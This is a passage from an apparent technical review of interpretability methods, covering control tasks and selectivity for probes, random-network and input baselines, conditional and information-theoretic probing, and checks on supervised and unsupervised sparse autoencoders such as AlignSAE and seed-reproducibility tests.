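| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

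On parts of speech, the large probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task, so its additional capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

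When each word has a label, word identity is the natural target for a control task, but other concepts need other control tasks. To check whether a sentiment probe can simply learn which film a review is about, one could give each film a random label and apply it to all reviews of that film. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the method to position. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position.

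The study used two controls. One gave all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe could learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so position still predicted success but nothing else did. The probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

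### A high score with a higher control

The most useful recent example is *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that demonstrate a task, minus the average on prompts that don't. Adding it to the activation for a new prompt can make the model perform the task without demonstrations. Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour, and trained probes with a hidden layer to predict the correct answers from the activations on prompts without demonstrations.

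On the object-colour task, the correct colour was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens between 82% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. When Nadaf shuffled which colour went with which object, the control probes scored between 88% and 99%, so the original scores are not strong evidence that the activations contain the colours of objects. Few colours are common, so a probe can list the most frequent ones without using the activation and usually include the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted all six models as successes.

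This control exposed a false positive, but it didn't show that colour information was missing. When ten guesses cover nearly all the possible answers, even a perfect probe can't beat the control by much. Counting only the top guess, or predicting each object's colour from a short list of equally common ones, would have tested the claim better.

### When selectivity misleads

Selectivity can also be negative for a factor that a network did learn. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia language models for 12 properties at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative throughout for two grammatical properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control task was easier because its labels depend only on the word,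 which a linear probe can easily identify, whereas both properties vary with the sentence. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something relevant.

How researchers split the data matters as much. For statistics about word sequences, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues put different sequences in the training and test sets, so memorising could not help the control probes. The control probes scored below zero, where zero is the score for predicting the average. Because selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control's, these negative scores raised it above the real probe's score. An assessor should therefore look at both scores as well as the difference.

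*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the idea behind the measure. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because the activations identify the words and so contribute to it.

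This objection seems right, and it changes what selectivity can show. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. But Hewitt and Liang report a linear part-of-speech probe with 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained recurrent network fed with ELMo's trained word embeddings. The recurrent layers had not learned what the probe found about parts of speech, because they were never trained.

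### Random networks and input baselines

The random-network control, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied to BERT, shows whether training made a difference. If m of K random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value (roughly, the probability of such a result if training had made no difference) is

p = (1 + m)/(1 + K).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five copies match the trained network, the value is 6/101, or about 0.06, no matter how far above chance the trained network scores.

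The random copies must be tested in the same way as the original, so a researcher who reports the best of 32 layers should also report the best of 32 for each copy. To show how searching can mislead, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested many components of a random BERT's activations on 300 film-review sentences, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. Some components correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% threshold. Among 200 unrelated components, we would expect about ten to do so by chance.

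Randomising only one block of layers, rather than the whole network, shows whether the result depends on what that block learned. Repeating the test on an earlier training checkpoint shows how much training the result requires. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This can test claims about individual entries of the activation vector, but not a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match restores the same predictions.

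A random network also differs from a trained one in many ways. To separate these differences, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, copied one property of a trained layer at a time into a random one. They then measured how well a decoder could reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. Copying the trained weights' singular vectors (roughly, the input patterns to which a layer responds and the output patterns it produces) improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 image classifiers. Matching how rarely the trained units were active tended to make it worse. Training can therefore remove information about the input as well as make it easier to use, so a probe for a concept visible in the raw input may do worse on a trained network than on a random one.

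The input baseline leaves out the network. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, as after "the keys to the cabinet". The probe was right about 93% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and predicting the most common answer for the last word was right 84.7% of the time. The last word alone was therefore enough to get about two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. That share is surprisingly high for a task that seems to require grammar, possibly because every sentence in the dataset had a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, so a singular last word like "cabinet" often meant a plural verb.

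*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026) aims to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training by comparing two sets of test items. Two sets nearly always differ superficially, so the paper compares its probes with the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences.

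No rule can determine how strong the input baseline should be. The network computes its activations from the input, so a classifier as powerful as the network could match any probe. The baseline has to be limited to processing that the assessor considers too trivial to count as representing the concept. For sentiment, it could reasonably use word counts but not a second language model.

### Conditional probing

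Subtracting a baseline's accuracy can give the wrong answer when the activation and the baseline contain different information. Suppose a word's label is +1 or −1, and 90% of words always have the same label. The baseline B contains the label for these words and 0 for the rest. The activation h does the reverse, with the correct label for ambiguous words and 0 for the others. If both labels are equally common and each probe guesses when it sees 0, the scores are:

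- B alone: 90% + 5% = 95%
- h alone: 10% + 45% = 55%
- B and h together: 100%, because B + h is always the label

By subtraction, the activation is 40 points worse than the baseline. Yet it resolves every ambiguous case, which is exactly what one would want a language model to do. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a measure that gives it credit:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

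Here [B; h] means that the probe receives both lists of numbers, and Perf is the probe's performance. The second probe receives zeros instead of the activation. In the example, the result is 100% − 95% = 5 percentage points.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, adds information about parts of speech to what its word embeddings already contain. Measured by conditional probing, this added information remained available in much deeper layers than ordinary comparisons had suggested. Scores in those comparisons fell in deeper layers because of information that the embeddings already contained. For sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings made little difference. ELMo's first layer after the embeddings added 0.17 bits by conditional probing and 0.18 by subtraction, out of about 1 bit.

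Those 0.17 bits may not come from training. A layer with random weights also combines neighbouring words, which might help with phrases such as "not good". A careful assessor would also run conditional probing on copies of the network with random weights and check that the trained network adds more than they do.

### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Those who favour simple probes, including Alain and Bengio as well as Hewitt and Liang, want a probe's success to reflect the activations, because a powerful probe could extract the words from the activation and learn to compute the concept from them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for always using the best-performing probe, whatever its size.

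Their argument starts from the inequality Harding also used, in which a probe's loss sets a lower bound on the information in the activation. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound, while a weak probe may miss information that is there. On this view, learning a task from the activations is the same as finding that the activations encode the task.

Hewitt and Liang noticed that the larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe usually got it right. They suspected that the larger probe was combining separate clues, such as the final "s", into a category that ELMo did not use. Pimentel and colleagues reply that larger probes are more accurate overall, so such errors are a reason to use an even better probe. They also object to penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words.

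If a network gives every sentence a different activation, one can in principle recover the sentence from the activation, so the activation contains exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their theory, a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the network. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract information, but do not define ease of extraction themselves.

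Their experiments compared a version of BERT trained on many languages with fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context. In English, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Probes on BERT left 0.23 bits unexplained and probes on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT did better in only five of 11 languages. In theory it can never do worse than fastText, because each of its activations also identifies the word. Where it did worse, the cause must be imperfect probes trained on limited data, so even a search for the strongest probe did not find all the information.

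Hewitt and colleagues answer with the example of an encrypted document. It contains the same information about its topic as the original, but only someone with the key can use it. They therefore measure the information available to a chosen family of probes, V. Uncertainty about the label Y given the activation h becomes

H_V(Y | h) = the lowest expected value of −log f(Y | h) for any probe f in V.

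If V contains every possible function, this quantity is the ordinary conditional entropy that Pimentel and colleagues estimate. If V contains only linear probes, it measures the information that is linearly available. Choosing V amounts to making a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept.

Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids choosing a single probe size by including the probe's complexity in its score. The score is the number of bits needed to send someone both the probe and the information about the labels that its predictions leave out. Sending 1,000 balanced binary labels directly takes 1,000 bits. A probe that takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 200 bits of uncertainty about the labels reduces the total to 300, but a probe that memorises the labels may take as many bits to describe as it saves.

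The right probe depends on the claim. To show that a network has a linear sentiment direction, a researcher should use a linear probe, because adding a hidden layer would weaken the evidence. A claim that a model no longer contains a piece of dangerous knowledge should be tested with the strongest probe available, because a simple one can badly underestimate what is there. *Reasoning Theater* found that a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers only 31.85% of the time, compared with 87.98% for an attention probe.

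For most other claims, reporting results for several probe sizes is better. Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders kept recovering more of the input from layers that compressed it, so no single score was definitive. But the difference between trained and random layers had the same sign for the smallest and largest decoders in 18 of 20 cases. Comparisons with a control may therefore depend less on the probe than the scores do.

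### Effects where the probes failed

Nadaf also used a series of increasingly powerful decoders. The simplest was the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer and needs no training. In 10 of the 72 model-task combinations, function vectors changed the model's behaviour as intended even though the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer. Probes with a hidden layer found it in five of those ten. The clearest case was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 naming the first letter of a word. The logit lens had the answer among its top ten tokens 8.1% of the time, the probe 91.2% and the control probe 34.6%.

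Every decoder failed in the other five cases. Nadaf considers these the strongest evidence that one can steer a model with something no decoder can read. They do show that a failed probe does not prove that a model lacks an ability. But three of the five involve object colour, where the measure could hardly have detected success. A simpler explanation than a hidden answer is that the probes examined activations from before the function vector was added, when the model may not have begun the task. If the vector works as an instruction, as Nadaf believes, later layers could compute the answer only after the vector was added.

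### The XOR puzzle

A factor can pass these controls and still be strange to attribute to a network. For two yes-or-no features a and b, "a XOR b" is true when exactly one of them is true. The four combinations of a and b form the corners of a square, and a linear probe given only a and b can label at most three of them correctly, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common.

In 2024 Samuel Marks reported that linear probes could decode XORs of unrelated features from language models. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about where cities are, half of them containing the word "not". Probes on Llama 2 13B could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a fact with no obvious use. When he scrambled the model's weights, probes could still detect each word but did no better than 75% on the XOR. The XOR therefore counts as dependent on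 training under the random-network control.

A toy network shows how this could happen without the network ever needing the XOR. Let a be 1 if the current word is "York", let b be 1 if the previous word is "New", and suppose one unit detects "New York" by computing

u = max(0, a + b − 1).

| a | b | u | a + b − 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

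The last column is a XOR b. A linear probe that receives a, b and u can therefore decode the XOR perfectly with weights 1, 1 and −2, even though the network computed u only to recognise a city.

In this *incidental* explanation, the XOR is a by-product of other computations. No single unit has to detect the combination of an arbitrary pair such as "Alice" and "not". Many useful units might each respond slightly differently when both features are present, and a probe could add up those differences. The scrambled model is evidence against a simpler version of this explanation, that any large nonlinear network would make XORs decodable.

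Alternatively, XORs may be useful. To classify a statement containing "not" as true or false, a model has to reverse the truth value of the rest of the sentence, and the result is the XOR of "contains 'not'" and "would be true without it". A model might have learned to combine many features in this way in case a later layer uses the result. That would explain XORs with no use of their own, but it is hard to test because almost any decodable combination would fit the explanation.

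The finding matters for ordinary probes too. Suppose a probe learns to detect feature *a* from texts in which feature *b* is always 0. On those texts, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so if both are equally prominent in the activations, the probe will give them equal weight and compute *a* + (*a* XOR *b*). On texts where *b* is 1, the XOR is 1 − *a*, so the sum is always 1 and the probe can't detect *a*, even though *b* is unrelated to the task.

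Probes often do better than this, probably because XORs are less prominent. If the XOR varies only s times as much as a, a probe with the smallest weights that fit the data computes a + s²(a XOR b), up to scale. The difference between texts with and without a then shrinks from 1 + s² when b is 0 to 1 − s² when b is 1. For s = 1/3, it falls from 1.11 to 0.89, so the margin for error is smaller.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) found support for this in a small network related to the toy one, built to compute whether both features in a pair are present. Both a feature and an XOR were linearly decodable, but the XOR required much larger weights. The squares of the published weights sum to about 46 for the feature and 267 for the XOR. Since probe training usually penalises large weights, it will tend to favour the feature.

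It is still unclear whether the toy network has an XOR factor. Since u = (a + b − (a XOR b))/2, the activations (a, b, u) and (a, b, a XOR b) differ only by a linear map, so networks with either set of activations can have identical outputs, as with opinion and warmth. Linear probes therefore give no evidence for "both are present" over "exactly one is present" as the network's third variable. In the toy network, an assessor can look at the unit and see that it detects "New York". In a language model, each activation is a sum of contributions from thousands of units, so the assessor has to find out what the later layers do with that activation.

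## Checking what label training adds to an autoencoder

Unlike a probe, which only has to predict a label, a supervised autoencoder also has to rebuild the activation from its units. Even so, a unit may match a human concept because of the labels used in training, so the match alone doesn't show that the concept is one of the parts that make up the activation. How much the labels could have contributed depends on where they enter the training.

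### Six units for six relations

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each biography contains six facts: a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The model then answered questions such as "Where did Jesse Kian Tate go to college?" The concept label is the relation the question asks about, in this case "university". The activation h comes from the last token of the question.

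The autoencoder has 10,000 free units, which may represent anything, and six *slots*, one for each relation. Its encoder computes z = max(0, Wh + b), and its decoder is linear. In the first training stage, which takes 100 passes through the data, it learns to reconstruct activations without labels. The second stage takes 500 passes and minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_align + 0.01 L_sep + 0.5 L_ans.

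- The *reconstruction* and *sparsity* losses are those of an ordinary SAE, except that the sparsity penalty covers only the free units.
- The *alignment* loss is the cross-entropy −log p_r, where r is the correct relation, p_r = exp(z_r) / Σ exp(z_r′), and the sum runs over the six slots.
- The *separation* loss penalises correlation between the slots and the free units.
- The *answer* loss penalises a small extra network for failing to predict the first token of the answer from the activity of the correct slot alone.

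Suppose a question about a university gives that slot an activity of 3 and the other five slots 0. Then p_r = e³/(e³ + 5) = 0.80, and the alignment loss is 0.22. Raising the activity to 6 reduces the loss to 0.01. Training therefore raises the activity of the correct slot and lowers that of the others.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the correct slot was the most active of the six, which would happen 16.7% of the time by chance. At layer 6 it happened on every training question and on 91.2% of questions with new phrasing, such as "alma mater" instead of "college". They also tried swaps, in which they added a multiple of another slot's decoder direction to the activation. For example, adding the direction for "major" to a question about a university should make GPT-2 name the person's major. To see what each loss contributed, they removed them one at a time:

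| Training | Correct slot most active, new phrasing | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment loss | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No separation loss | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer loss | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the alignment loss, the slots match the relations no better than chance, which is unsurprising because nothing else links each slot to a particular relation. The last row is harder to explain, since the alignment loss should be enough to fit the labels. Skipping the unsupervised stage made little difference, and the correct slot was still the most active on 97% of training questions. Yang and colleagues accept that the supervised training produces the one-to-one match and that the match need not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the relations.

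### Labels after training, or in place of an encoder

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, brought in the labels later. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a model's activations and froze it. For each concept, such as smiling, they then used 1,000 images to fit a linear map from the units to a change in the activation,

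Δh = Wz + b,

so that adding Δh would make the face smile. The label was a short text. CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, judged whether the edited image had moved towards the description, and a further loss penalised unnecessary changes. He and colleagues took the units with the largest weights in W as the units for smiling and amplified them to check the effect.

The labels can't have shaped these units, but the ranking returns a list of top units for every concept, including concepts that no unit represents. For smiling, amplifying the chosen units changed a classifier's score for the target about 4.5 times as much as its average score for other attributes. For "big nose", the ratio was only 1.06. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) addresses the same problem. It trains codes for a language model's activations to resemble small pictures of concepts, and it gives each activation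 the picture of the most similar concept. There is always a most similar concept, even when the match is poor, so the method gives weak matches less weight in the loss.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, did without an encoder. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, combining attributes such as blond hair, blue eyes and being on a boat. Each concept has ten entries in the code. The entries are zero if the prompt lacks the concept, and otherwise they take learned values that are the same for every prompt. Because the values never vary and the decoder is linear, each concept contributes one fixed vector v to the reconstruction:

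ĥ = y₁v₁ + y₂v₂ + … + y_K v_K,

where y is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 otherwise. The model thus amounts to a regression of the activations on the labels. Its code would match the labels perfectly even if someone had assigned them by tossing coins, so the only real test is what the vectors do on new combinations. El Harzli and colleagues swapped brown hair for blond in settings where the training prompts had no blond, blue-eyed characters. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though they warn that this may be an easy case and that edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture.

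| Method | Where the label enters | Guaranteed by construction |
|---|---|---|
| AlignSAE | In the loss that trains the slots | Training rewards each slot for matching its relation |
| CASL | After the units are fixed | The labels did not shape the units, and every concept gets a list of top units |
| Decoder-only autoencoder | In the code itself | The code matches the labels, whatever they are |

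### The probe inside the autoencoder

A slot can match its label without telling us any more than a probe would. Take a linear probe that predicts the six relations and an ordinary SAE for the same activations, and combine them as follows:

1. Use the SAE's units as the free units.
2. Use the probe's six outputs as the slots. Add the same large constant to all six so that none is negative. The constant cancels in p_r, so the predictions stay the same.
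3. Set the slots' decoder weights to zero.

The result reconstructs activations exactly as well as the SAE and predicts labels exactly as well as the probe. Its slots do not affect the reconstruction, much like the extra entry that the head ignores in Sevetlidis's network.

AlignSAE's separation loss discourages this solution. If the free units cannot correlate with the slots, the decoder needs the slots to rebuild whatever part of the activation varies with the relation. This is probably why swaps almost never worked without this loss. But the loss would have the same effect for any label that a probe can decode. A supervised autoencoder fitted to Network B, the random network that preserves word counts, could therefore have a sentiment unit that sorts 95% of reviews correctly and also helps with reconstruction.

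Some measures of success therefore mostly show that training worked. Yang and colleagues scored how far each relation depends on a single unit, and report 0.173 for AlignSAE and 0.000 for an ordinary SAE of the same design. They point out that the zero is expected, because nothing in unsupervised training encourages one unit to stand for one relation.

A failure to match the labels can be more informative than a success. At layer 0, the correct slot was most active on only 23.2% of the training questions, despite the same labels and losses. Every question ends in a question mark, and the first layer has probably mixed little of the question into that token's activation, so training with labels could not supply the missing information. However, a network with random weights also mixes words together across its layers, so the improvement by layer 6 doesn't show that GPT-2 learned to represent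 relations.

### Retraining with other labels or another network

Retraining on shuffled labels is the simplest control, and it should leave the six slots at about chance (16.7%) on new questions. Invented labels that carry over to new texts are a harder test, as they are for probes. An assessor could divide the 1,000 people at random into six groups, train a slot for each group and test the slots on new phrasings of questions about the same people. These slots might do well, because GPT-2 has to represent whom a question is about. If they matched their labels and helped the reconstruction as much as the relation slots did, the relation slots' results would be evidence only of what this autoencoder can do with any decodable label.

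The next control is to fit the same autoencoder, with the real labels, to a randomised network. The assessor has to decide what to randomise. Heap and colleagues compared three versions of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- all weights redrawn at random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept;
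- the original weights from before training.

On several measures, the trained model's SAEs were more similar to those for the redrawn networks than to those for the untrained network, possibly because redrawing preserved the scale of the weights. An assessor who compared the trained model only with the untrained network could therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the network had learned. Keeping the trained embeddings gives the strictest comparison for claims about what the later layers learned.

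Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Explanations of the resulting SAE units scored close to chance. The interpretability score can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but a model with random weights preserves enough of the text's structure for its SAE units to score well.

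### What the reconstruction loses

To find out whether a labelled unit is merely a probe attached to an autoencoder, an assessor can set it to zero and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Let r be the reconstruction error h − D(z), and let d be the unit's direction in the decoder. Removing a unit with activity z_j changes the error to r + z_j d, so the squared error rises by

z_j²‖d‖² + 2z_j(r·d).

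If the decoder ignores the unit, d is zero and the error stays the same. If the error rises, the activations vary along the unit's direction, at least on the texts tested. A rise rules out the combined probe and SAE described above, but not an imposed factor, because Network B's activations also vary with the number of kind words.

The increase means little without a comparison. A good comparison would be a slot trained on invented labels that is active about as often, because removing a unit that is active more often usually does more damage. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* when they compared SAE units that recur from one training run to the next with units that don't. The recurring units were active on 0.44% of tokens and the others on 0.18%, so they removed four non-recurring units for every recurring one. Removing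 the recurring units still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

Comparisons between layers are less reliable. AlignSAE's reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6 than at layer 0, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the structure the slots impose. But transformer activations usually grow with depth, which would increase the error with or without slots. An unsupervised autoencoder fitted to layer 6 would show how much of the increase comes from the labels.

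### Finding the factor a second time

The usual reliability test for an ordinary SAE is to retrain it from different random starting weights. That test is much weaker for a supervised unit, because both runs use the same labels. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, whatever weights it starts from. The labels also pull a slot towards the same solution in every run, though a slot is not quite a probe. Shuffled labels would do the same if both runs used the same shuffle.

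It is better to change the labels. For sentiment, an assessor could train one unit on annotators' judgments and another on reviewers' star ratings, then compare the units' directions. Researchers commonly count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, but this can be too lenient. Suppose the activation is again (s₁, s₂), with s₁ for opinion and s₂ for warmth. If the annotators respond equally to both and the star ratings depend only on opinion, the units will lie along (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so they count as the same factor even though they would respond differently to a cold but favourable review.

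An assessor can also look for the factor in a dictionary of units trained without labels. AlignSAE's relations would fail this check, because an ordinary SAE spread each of them over hundreds or thousands of units, and no single unit accounted for much of the total activity. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for sememes, the basic units of meaning that experts use to annotate concepts in the HowNet database. Only about 1% of sememes closely matched a single SAE unit, and most needed a combination of more than six units.

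Hu and colleagues conclude that networks build human concepts from finer components. To check that their search had not created the matches, they showed that searching across more layers didn't improve the scores. A more direct control would be to search for combinations that match invented groups of words, because a search with many units to choose from can match even a meaningless group. Few human concepts seem to have their own unit in an unsupervised dictionary, so failing to find such a unit is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

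### How far unsupervised runs agree

Unsupervised dictionaries often disagree with each other. Paulo and Belrose paired the units of two SAEs one to one so as to maximise the average similarity. They counted a unit as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used similar methods on smaller dictionaries. The networks and matching rules differ, but agreement is clearly lower for large dictionaries:

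| Units in the dictionary | Matched between seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose (Pythia-160M) |
| 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose (Llama 3 8B) |

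Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these units had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a unit can be easy to interpret without being reproducible. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting agreement across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

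Gerasimov and colleagues measured the reproducibility of individual units by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 units, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a unit *stable* if at least 95% of the other runs contained a unit with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and *unstable* if at most 5% did. About 52% of units were stable and 10% were unstable. According to automatic explanations, 39% of the unstable units responded to substrings, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Longer training reduced the share of unstable units, which levelled off at about 8%.

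They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable units fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the units could still score highly. Stability is therefore one of the more useful checks on an unsupervised unit, because it distinguished the trained network from the random one when interpretability scores might not have.

A unit that is unstable, meaning it doesn't reappear in every training run, may still be part of a real structure in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated activations with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a unit for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable units from different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space. If a second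 run lacks a particular unit, an assessor should check whether several units from that run together cover the same direction.

To build a more reproducible dictionary, they pooled units from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and briefly retrained them. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Some units became less reproducible during retraining, which suggests that less stable directions also help the reconstruction. The selection guarantees that these units agree with the runs used to choose them, so that agreement is no further evidence for the units, and an assessor should compare them with new runs.

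Hu and colleagues also favour "stable" units but use the word differently. Their measure reflects whether the units in a single dictionary overlap little enough to be told apart. If K units can be active at once, the overlap between any two should be below 1/(2K − 1), or about 0.026 for K = 20. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, dictionaries that scored higher on this measure also tended to have units with more consistent meanings (a rank correlation of 0.71). A dictionary could score well and still share no units with a dictionary from another training run.

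Even agreement between runs can result from the training procedure. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, which were designed to improve stability, appeared more stable because the runs shared the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about matches between layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, because its makers used the same random seed throughout.

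Matching directions don't guarantee that two networks work in the same way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained SAEs on small transformers that had been trained with different seeds. At least 98% of units had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, but predictions about the effects of individual components didn't transfer reliably from one network to another.

### Partly random dictionaries

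*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for caution even if the labelled factor turns up in an unsupervised SAE that reconstructs activations well and has easily interpreted units.

They generated artificial activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then fitted four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, all four explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore did not show which kind of SAE had recovered more features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and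 the others found almost none.

For language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could learn only in part. One version had random decoder directions that training could not change, and another had a random, fixed encoder. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust each decoder direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs:

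| Test | Soft-frozen SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one unit | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling this version "random" overstates how constrained it was, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and only about 30% of the units with a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. But a cosine of 0.6 is below the usual threshold for a match, so an SAE can apparently pass all four tests with directions that would not count as matching the right ones.

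The size of the dictionary also makes chance matches likely. Suppose someone searches 73,728 units, the number in these SAEs for Gemma, for the one that best tracks sentiment on 200 reviews. If the units varied independently and none were related to sentiment, the best would still have a correlation of about 0.3 with the labels. The assessor should therefore choose the unit on one set of reviews and test it on another.

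A match with an unsupervised unit shows that the labels did not create the direction. The match is stronger evidence that the factor exists in the network if the unit reappears when the autoencoder is retrained with new seeds and is missing from sparse autoencoders trained on randomised copies of the network. Without those checks, both autoencoders may have found the same property of the text.

### When an imposed factor is good enough

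If a concept is known in advance, a classifier trained on labels usually detects it better than an unsupervised dictionary does. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons. In one, classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, did no better with SAE units than with the original activations, even with few examples or faulty labels. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did. Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction contains no more information than the activation it came from, and usually less. They recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

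These comparisons support using labels, but not necessarily an autoencoder, since logistic regression on activations is an ordinary probe and doesn't need one. AlignSAE adds a decoder, so it provides a direction for changing the activation as well as one for reading it.

An imposed factor can also be useful, just as the Greenwich meridian is a convention that sailors have navigated by for well over a century. A slot that identifies the relation in 91% of newly phrased questions could help someone monitor which kind of fact a model is retrieving, whether or not GPT-2 has a corresponding unit. El Harzli and colleagues' hair-colour vectors are similarly useful for editing images, whether or not the network has a matching unit. The user has to test such a factor under the conditions in which it will be used, and describe it as a tool for reading or changing the network rather than a discovery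 about how the network works.

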